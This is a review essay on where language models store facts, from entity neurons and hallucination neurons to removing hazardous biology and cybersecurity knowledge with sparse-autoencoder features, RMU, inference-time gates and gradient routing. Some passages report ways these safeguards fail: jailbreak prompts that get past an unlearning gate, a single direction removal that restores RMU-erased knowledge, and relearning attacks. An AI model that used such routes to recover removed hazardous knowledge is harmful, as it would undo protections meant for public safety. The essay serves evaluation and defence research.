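In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to a particular entity regardless of what is asked about it. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Their 200 entities include 48 people and 82 places, and many of the rest are films.

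They put each name into templates such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activity at the last token of the name. They expressed this activity as $z$, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. The neuron's score was

$$S = \frac{\text{mean}(z)^2}{\text{sd}(z)}.$$

A neuron that averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1 scores 16, while one that averages 6 with a standard deviation of 6 scores 6. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole model became the candidate entity cell.

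The team used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron could score highly by chance. A neuron with $z$ values of 1.00 and 1.01 would score about 200, while a much more active one with values of 10 and 12 would score 121. Still, the results weren't random. In Qwen2.5-7B base, the model with the clearest effects, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

Yona and colleagues repeated the search with different forms of a few names. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. These neurons therefore respond to more than one sequence of letters.

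However, some neurons in the researchers' full list may respond to the last word of a name more than to the entity. Three pairs of entities each share a neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activity at that word. But the last word can't explain everything, since Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons.

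### Suppressing and activating entity cells

To suppress a neuron, the researchers multiplied its activity by factors as low as −3. Suppressing the neuron for Obama reduced recall of facts about him from 1 to 0.123, on a scale that accounts for the model's answers when an unfamiliar name replaces his. Recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression caused a similarly selective loss for 131 of the 200 entities.

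Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 changes it four times as much as ablation would. As with the negative clamps in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model may have failed because reversing the activation disrupted it, rather than because recall depended on the neuron. The test also compares entities rather than neurons, so it doesn't show that the model would still have recalled the facts about Obama if a different neuron had been suppressed.

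The activation test is more convincing. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's state at X to the average for all entities. They then changed one neuron's activity to

$$m + \alpha(v - m),$$

where $m$ is its average across entities and $v$ its value for the missing one. If $m$ is 1 and $v$ is 9, then $\alpha = 1$ gives the natural value of 9, and $\alpha = 16$ gives 129. They tried nine values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 200 and used the best for each entity. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely.

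Given the real name, the model correctly answered only 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities. On those 109, activating the right neuron restored the correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for activating another entity's neuron and 1.8% for the average state alone. Choosing the best $\alpha$ inflates the 63.3%, but not by enough to explain it, because nine independent attempts with a 1.8% chance each would succeed at least once only about 15% of the time. Using five neurons instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42, out of 79.

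One neuron was therefore often enough to bring out correct facts, which the suicide experiment did not test. But the Obama neuron might only make "Michelle", "Hawaii" and "Democratic" more likely after any question. The model could then pass a top-five test without connecting the right answer to the right question. Checking whether "Michelle" also becomes more likely when the question is about Obama's birthplace would help settle this.

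### Weaker effects in other models

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 and four other model families. Here an activation counts as a success if it raises the answer's probability to at least 30% of its value with the real name, and clearly above its value with no activation or with the wrong neuron activated. Up to five neurons were allowed per entity.

| Model | Entities with selective loss after suppression | Of these, entities recovered by activation | Recovered, as a share of all 200 |
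|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

In the last four models, alternative forms of a name led to the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. OLMo did well on activation, but suppressing a neuron in it also harmed recall of facts about the control entity.

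Results were better within the Qwen family. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. Qwen3-8B also had early candidates for every entity, but only 42 qualified for the activation test, and the right neuron outperformed the controls less clearly.

Yona and colleagues suggest that training data might explain the differences. They chose popular entities, so even in Qwen2.5 the results may not extend to obscure people. Hochman and colleagues found evidence that recall is spread over many layers, but they found it in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, where entity cells had weaker effects. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to.

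### Removing knowledge neurons from GPT-2

Another study from April 2026 seems to point the other way. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' scoring method to the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh set the 20 highest-ranked neurons to zero. The probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, and it increased on 17 of the 20 prompts. It should have fallen if those neurons stored the fact.

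Mostly the same neurons also appeared regardless of the fact. Eight of them were among the top 20 on at least 16 of the prompts, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Balogh interprets them as routing information by adjusting a prediction that earlier parts of the model have already assembled, often pushing it towards common words such as "the". Removing them lets the factual answer through. In a further test, copying the neurons' activity from one country's prompt to another's transferred the capital in none of five cases.

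The 8-point rise is hard to interpret. Under Dai and colleagues' definition, removing a neuron with a high positive score lowers the probability of the right answer. Removing 20 top-ranked neurons together could raise that probability only if the neurons interact strongly, or if the ranking ignored signs and so included neurons that work against the answer, in which case a rise would be unsurprising.

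A different test gives better support for the routing view. Balogh added up the contributions of most of the neurons in GPT-2 Small's last block to see which words they promoted on their own. The right answer was among the top ten words for only 18 of 160 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals, so the block evidently doesn't supply the model's knowledge of capitals.

This counts against facts being stored in the top layers, where Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons, although Balogh leaves open whether BERT works the same way. It has little bearing on entity cells, which are mostly in the first few layers of a much larger model. A neuron in those early layers can help identify who a question is about before the model looks up any facts, while one in the last layer can only adjust a nearly complete answer. Balogh also accepts earlier evidence that feed-forward blocks in the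 middle layers promote correct answers.

### The search for hallucination neurons

Even when a neuron passes causal tests, others might have passed them too. One way to check is to compare the chosen neurons with random ones. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *H-Neurons*, a study of hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. They trained a probe to predict from neuron activity whether an answer was false, using an L1 penalty to set most neurons' weights to zero. In six models, the probe kept at most 0.35 neurons per thousand. These neurons predicted whether answers to trivia questions were false with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. Amplifying the chosen neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises.

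In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues tested the claim on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that a model always or never got right. A few neurons could again detect false answers, though accuracy varied with the type of question. In Gemma, nine neurons ranked a false trivia answer above a true one 81% of the time. The figure was 97% with eight neurons on biomedical questions, but only 63% with four neurons on questions from web searches.

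The selected neurons were far from unique, however. If two neurons are nearly always active together, an L1 probe tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron that the probe had left out. Refitting the probe on resampled data gave sets with an average overlap of 0.45 to 0.69, where overlap is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the total number of distinct neurons in them. For example, two sets of eight that share five neurons have an overlap of 5/11, or 0.45. A probe that spreads its weight across correlated neurons ranked at most a quarter of the selected neurons near the top.

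No neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question, but the trivia and biomedical sets shared four, far more than expected by chance. The trivia probe also worked well on biomedical answers. The model evidently contains the signal, but a probe can read it from many different small sets of neurons.

Cavus and colleagues give only weak evidence for their further claim that silencing the neurons they chose has a larger effect than silencing random ones. Silencing the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have nothing to do with which neurons they chose. Their significance test compares silencing with no intervention, not with the random control. The drop is also odd, because silencing neurons that cause false answers should make a model more accurate. One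 possible reason is that they silenced every neuron with a non-zero weight, which can include some that are more active on true answers. Gao and colleagues changed only neurons associated with false answers.

They conclude that the neurons detect hallucination but do not uniquely localise it. Entity cells could have the same problem, because several neurons may be active together on "Obama" and the search keeps only the top one. That would weaken any claim that the model relies on this particular neuron, but it would not weaken the activation result.

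### Access and storage

A neuron stores a fact if the fact is in the neuron's own weights, so that destroying those weights destroys the fact. It gives access to a fact if its activity leads other parts of the model to supply the fact, which would remain in the model even if the neuron were destroyed. Suppressing or activating a neuron can't show which role it plays, because suppressing either kind would block recall and activating either kind could restore it.

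Yona and colleagues favour the view that entity cells give access to facts spread across the model. The way neurons work gives this view some support, because the Obama neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream whether the question is about his wife or his birthplace, so something else has to select the answer. But that vector could already contain many facts about him, with later layers only choosing between them.

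Hochman and colleagues test whether a fact is already available at a given layer by copying the state at a name from that layer into all the layers above it, which stops those layers from adding anything. If the model still answers correctly, the fact was already available. In Qwen3 8B, this first worked at about layer 8 on average. The six Qwen3 entity cells that Yona and colleagues list as examples are all in layers 0 to 4, which suggests that later layers still contribute to recalling the fact after the cell has acted. A direct test would apply the procedure to these cells' entities, copying the state from immediately after each cell.

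Another test would be to suppress the Obama neuron and then ask the model who "the 44th president of the United States" is married to. If the model still named his wife, it would still have the fact, and suppression would have blocked only one way of retrieving it. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because retrieval from the description might also depend on that neuron.

Facts can remain in a model after it loses the ability to use them. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned facts one after another. With one training method, some earlier facts became unusable, and the model often answered questions about them with the newest fact. Yet statements of the unusable facts kept about 69% of their log-probability gain from the original training.

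The difference matters when removing knowledge, including hazardous knowledge. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the components that look up a fact from those that later extract the answer, and argues that edits made mainly to the extraction components are less robust. Suppressing an entity cell could have a similar weakness if the model can retrieve the same facts by another route.

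## Removing hazardous biology knowledge through features

The entity cells controlled recall of a few harmless facts about one person or place. Hazardous knowledge covers whole fields, and developers usually want to remove it from a model rather than elicit it. Since 2024, several teams have tried to remove it by suppressing the SAE features that are active on a dangerous subject. They have become good at making models fail tests of the subject, but these failures are only limited evidence of where the knowledge is stored.

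### The WMDP questions

Most of this work relies on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues had experts write four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. One version has 4,157 questions. Later studies use a version with 3,668, of which 1,273 are about biology.

The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because publishing dangerous questions would help attackers. They cover related knowledge, such as things a person would have to learn first, and experts removed any question they considered sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions private and tested two models on them. Both models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, so the proxy seems to track the more dangerous material.

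Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to turn facts into a plan. The first claim is reasonable for a model that never learned the subject, but much less so for a model that someone has altered to lower its score.

The usual yardstick for unlearning is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which the same team developed. RMU retrains a few of the model's layers with a loss of roughly this form:

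$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x_{\text{hazard}}) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_{\text{safe}}) - h_0(x_{\text{safe}})\rVert^2.$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector in the retrained model, $h_0$ is the one in the original model, and $u$ is a fixed random direction. The first term drives the activations on hazardous texts towards a meaningless vector of size $c$. The second term keeps the activations on harmless texts at their original values. The formula does not refer to any particular fact, neuron or feature.

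Average scores can hide the damage such methods do. CUT, a related method in one version of the WMDP paper, lowered the biology score of the open model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, two of the 57 MMLU subjects. If the subjects counted equally, a 30-point drop in one would lower the average by about half a point.

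### One feature and one question

*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) describes the first direct attempt to unlearn WMDP biology with SAE features. The work began with gemma-2b-it, a small chat model that answered 560 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly (44.0%, compared with about 25% from guessing). If the model knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed the rest, then $k + (1-k)/4 = 0.44$, so $k$ is about 25%.

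To select questions that the model could reliably answer, the researchers tested each one with its four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the 172 that the model got right every time.

Some of the questions that gemma-2b-it answers correctly may need little biology. The longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, so always choosing it would score almost as well as gemma-2b-it. On 39 of the 172 questions, the model chose the right option in every order of the options even when Farrell and colleagues left the question out of the prompt. An intervention that only disrupted the model's ability to guess from the options would therefore look like partial unlearning.

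They clamped a feature to a fixed negative value only at tokens where it was active. They also tried clamping it to zero, which is plain ablation.

The main example is a feature that is active on text about evolution, selection and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues tested it on one question about a related subject. When they ablated the feature, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. As they set the feature's activation further below zero, the probability shifted to one of the wrong answers, until that answer had more than 99%. The loss on ordinary web text hardly rose, and the model did no worse on unrelated exam questions. When the researchers reordered the answer options, the model got 19 of the 24 versions wrong, close to the 18 expected from guessing.

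They report that single features can unlearn some of the questions, but this is the only example they work through, and they don't say how many questions a feature affects. A feature disrupted between 2 and 24 orderings, depending on the feature and the question. They also compared the biology features with randomly chosen features that were active on the same prompt. Some random features did nothing, while others changed the answer but did a lot of other damage. This is decent evidence that the biology features are specific.

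The model still answered correctly without the feature's normal contribution, so this result isn't evidence that the features are necessary. It failed only when the researchers pushed the feature further below zero than it ever rises above zero on these texts. The model also gave a particular wrong answer 99% probability, which a model that has lost a fact doesn't normally do.

A simpler explanation may be that the model stopped identifying the correct option without losing any knowledge of evolution. The feature was active mainly on the words of that option, so a strong negative push would have changed how the model processed it in particular. Asking the same question without options would help to distinguish this from a loss of knowledge.

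### Many features at once

To cover more of the test, Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 features in a newer model, gemma-2-2b-it. They discarded features that were often active on Wikipedia text and ranked the rest by how often they were active on hazardous papers. With 10 to 20 features, they could make the model unlearn a large part of the test. At similar levels of unlearning, the model made more mistakes than an RMU model on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but its loss on web text rose less.

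Clamping a feature changes the model's activations along that feature's direction, but only when the feature is active. Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction matters by keeping the activation condition and replacing the direction with that of a random feature. This made unlearning much weaker in gemma-2-2b-it, but in gemma-2b-it the random directions worked just as well as the original ones. It seems that the biology features in gemma-2b-it served only to detect when to intervene, and that any large change to the activations would then have worked.

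In March 2025, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues replied with two new clamping rules in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. The first clamps a feature only when its activity passes a small threshold, rather than whenever it is above zero. The second uses the biology features only as triggers. When one of them is active enough, the rule clamps a different feature, whose label concerns refusal, to a value far below zero.

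They report that their approach preserves more harmless knowledge than the earlier clamping did. It still preserves less than RMU. On four MMLU subjects, the base version of Gemma 2 2B fell from 57.1% to 55.2% with the threshold rule and to 53.5% with the refusal rule, while the RMU version scored 58.3%. The refusal rule wins on the combined score that they propose,

$$\text{score} = R_{\text{good}}\,(1 - R_{\text{bad}}),$$

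where $R$ is the share of the above-chance accuracy that survives. For the refusal rule this is 0.88 × 0.94 ≈ 0.82, and for RMU 1.00 × 0.81 = 0.81. The lead is tiny, and it comes from pushing hazardous accuracy closer to chance at the expense of harmless knowledge.

In a small trial of the refusal rule, the steered model answered a hazardous question with gibberish, as the RMU model did, although the feature's label suggests that turning it down should make the model refuse less. The rule again seems to detect hazardous questions and then disrupt the model in a way that has little to do with the label of the feature it uses.

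Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, improved the alarm. For each input they compute the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{tokens with a chosen feature active}}{\text{all tokens}}.$$

They clamp the features only if $\rho$ is higher than it is on 95% of harmless texts. A passing mention of a virus in a history question therefore doesn't trigger clamping, whereas the earlier rule would have clamped the features at that word. They also chose the features differently, so the new rule may not account for all of the improvement.

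These interventions all run alongside the model, so anyone who has the weights can leave them out. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) changed the weights instead. It selected features that were much more active on hazardous texts than on harmless ones from the same field, then used LoRA to train the model to suppress those features on the hazardous texts. A developer searching by label would have missed two of the features selected in Gemma. One has a label about flowers but is also active on text about viral replication, and the other has a label about financial crises but is also active on text about poisoning and terrorism.

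The table compares the biology results with RMU's in the same study. All figures are percentages.

| Study and model | Hazard score, original | With features | With RMU | General score, original | With features | With RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, refusal rule | 58.6 | 27.2 | 31.5 | 57.1 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| Muhamed and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B chat version | 100 | 29.6 | 50.0 | 100 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
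| Ashuach and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 55.3 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Ashuach and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3 | 30.9 | 34.5 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 59.5 |

The second row starts at 100 because Muhamed and colleagues used only questions that the model got right in all 24 orders. Their version of Farrell and colleagues' method lowered the score on these questions to 59.2%. RMU's results vary a lot from row to row. It did not reduce Gemma's general knowledge score in one study but reduced it by 3.5 points in another, so a narrow win over RMU may be due as much to settings and choice of questions as to the method.

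By 2025, suppressing features could match or beat retraining on this test. It still had side effects, as steering features did in Claude 3 Sonnet. Ashuach and colleagues had the models write passages about biology, many of them on harmless subjects, and graded their fluency from 0 to 2. Llama's average fell from 1.24 to 0.77 with their method and to 0.56 with RMU.

### An alarm without a push

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, September 2026) introduces ARIA, which trains a simple classifier on SAE features to recognise when a model is dealing with the forbidden subject. When the classifier fires, the system answers "I don't know" instead of steering the model's activations.

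On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, the accuracy of two small models fell from about 32% to 0.00%, while their MMLU scores fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points. A model that had lost the knowledge and was guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero means that the system declined to answer every question, and the models' weights did not change.

The team also looked at why harmless questions sometimes set off the alarm. Several of the features that caused this responded to a style of answering. One was active on confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the hazardous training examples but have nothing to do with cybersecurity. A feature that reliably separates hazardous from harmless texts may therefore be detecting how the texts are written. The earlier studies also chose features by comparing two collections of text, so the same could be true of theirs.

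### Redirecting whole activations

A method from May 2026 did as well without choosing any units at all. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, sort the texts to be forgotten into clusters by subject and record the model's average activation vector for each. A separate small model then compares each prompt with the clusters. If the prompt is close to one, the method takes that cluster's average, removes the part it shares with harmless text, and turns the residual stream away from what is left:

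$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h - \alpha v}{\lVert h - \alpha v\rVert}.$$

Suppose $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\alpha v = (3, 0)$. Subtracting $\alpha v$ from $h$ gives $(0, 4)$, and rescaling the result to length 5 gives $(0, 5)$. This vector has a different direction from $h$ but the same length, so it disturbs the later layers less than $(0, 4)$ would.

The method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. With RMU, the scores were 28.20% and 57.50%, respectively. Chance on the cybersecurity questions is 25%, so the method cut the model's margin above chance by 92%, from 18.1 points to 1.5.

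So a developer can remove a model's performance on one subject and preserve the rest without knowing which units matter for that subject. This weakens the feature results as evidence of localisation, because both approaches affect test scores selectively. In this method, the selectivity comes largely from the gate. When Turani and colleagues applied a single vector to every prompt in a test about fictional authors, their smallest model lost all its measured usefulness. The gate takes only the prompt as input, not the activations of the model it protects, so it can't contain any information about where that model stores knowledge.

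The result doesn't show that cybersecurity knowledge is spread out, either, because a push that disturbs the whole residual stream would also disturb a single crucial feature, if there were one.

The rotation does have some effect. In the test about fictional authors, Turani and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. The model still gave the forgotten answers almost the same probability as before, whereas the rotation made them much less likely. But they state that the content stays in the parameters and that removing the stored vectors restores the original model. The gate also missed 14% of the questions it should have caught, and 26% when the team put them in standard jailbreak prompts.

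### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A model can fail a multiple-choice test for many reasons besides lacking the knowledge. It may refuse to answer, or its activations may be too scrambled for it to process the question. It may also default to one option. After RMU, gemma-2b-it chose option A on 62% of the questions, up from 25%. In the terms used for entity cells, such a model may have lost access to knowledge that it still stores.

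After applying CUT, Li and colleagues checked in two ways for knowledge the model might still hold. Probes trained to pick the right answer from the model's internal activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would bring out the answers to two questions succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps but had not succeeded on the altered model after 2,500.

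Both results are encouraging, but CUT and RMU distort activations on hazardous text, so nobody could read the answers from those activations even if the weights still contained them. Farrell and colleagues cite an experiment by Arditi and Chughtai in which removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations restored a significant part of the lost knowledge. This suggests that RMU had not erased that part from the weights.

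Relearning tests examine the weights more directly. Researchers train the altered model on text about the forgotten subject and measure how quickly it recovers. Any model will learn from such text, so they need to compare it with a model that never saw the subject. If the altered model learns much faster, it probably still had knowledge of the subject.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with ordinary biology as the subject to forget. It measured how much training each version needed to predict biology articles as well as a normal model.

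| How the model lost biology | Training steps to recover | Biology tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after normal training | 50 | 13 million |
| Never saw the biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Never saw biology or related subjects | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model recovered about seven times as fast as the model with the strictest filter, so most of its biology knowledge must have survived. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with another method that alters a finished model. After a little training on the unlearned fields, that model performed nearly as well as one that had never unlearned them.

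The evidence for the feature-based methods is weaker. ARIA's score stayed at or below 0.25% after further training, but this mainly shows that its detector still worked, because the knowledge was never removed from the underlying model. CRISP does change the weights, but Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the knowledge may persist in distributed form and that they have not established how well the method resists attempts to extract that knowledge.

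### Making knowledge local during training

If it is hard to find a subject's units in a finished model, a developer could decide before training where the model will store that subject. Cloud and colleagues proposed this approach, called gradient routing, in 2024. It masks some of the gradients used in training. A gradient determines how training adjusts a weight, so masking it leaves that weight unchanged. The post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* describes one form of the method, in which developers add new parts to the network, route the dangerous material into them during training, and delete them afterwards.

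In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published a refined version called selective gradient masking. They reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in every layer of the Wikipedia model for biology. When the model trained on an article with a biology label, only the reserved weights changed. The researchers switched these weights off for a sample of articles without that label, so that the model learned to work without them. Training on everything else went on as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

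The finished model was worse at biology than either of the filtered models at any given level of general ability. It also took 350 steps to relearn the subject, as many as the model with the strictest filter. However, it needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

A model trained on biology with gradient masking could end up knowing less of it than a model that never saw the biology articles, because labels are imperfect. Articles on medicine, chemistry or the environment also contain plenty of biology, and if a filter removes only the biology articles, the model still learns from the rest in the normal way. With gradient masking, much of this unlabeled biology seems to end up in the reserved weights too.

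The researchers measured this in a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters. Even with no masking, unlabelled Spanish text also produced much stronger updates in the reserved weights than English text did, which suggests that new material on a subject tends to be stored in the weights already used for it.

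Roland and colleagues applied the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, gives each sensitive field its own small module of extra neurons in every layer. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, each a tenth as wide as the main feed-forward block. Deleting a module left the model close to one that had never been trained on that field, even after an attempt to make it relearn the material. A developer could include the virology module for a vetted laboratory and remove it for everyone else.

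They score a model by the fraction of a normal model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a test with children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was on and 0.61 on one whose module was off. A separate model trained without any stories on the second topic scored 0.65 on it. Even complete removal of a topic leaves a good deal of ability to predict stories about it, since most of what makes a story predictable isn't specific to its topic. Larger models with a module deleted were still better at the removed field than smaller ones, though they fell further behind a normal model of their own size.

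Shilov and colleagues used models too small for WMDP to be informative, and a higher loss on biology articles is only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone do harm. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its production models.

In the models with reserved weights, setting the right units to zero is enough to remove the hazardous knowledge, without pushing them to negative values. Ablation therefore works when the knowledge is in the units that researchers remove. Setting a biology feature to zero did nothing in gemma-2b-it, but that failure need not mean ablation is too weak a method.

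The need for masking suggests that ordinary training doesn't confine a subject to a small group of neurons. But an ordinary model might have a compact group of biology neurons that nobody has found. A direct test would be to remove the 64 neurons per layer that matter most for biology from a normally trained copy of the Wikipedia model, then run the same relearning test. Even the deliberately localised models needed dozens of neurons in every layer for one subject, so it would be surprising if an ordinary model stored a subject in a single neuron or feature.
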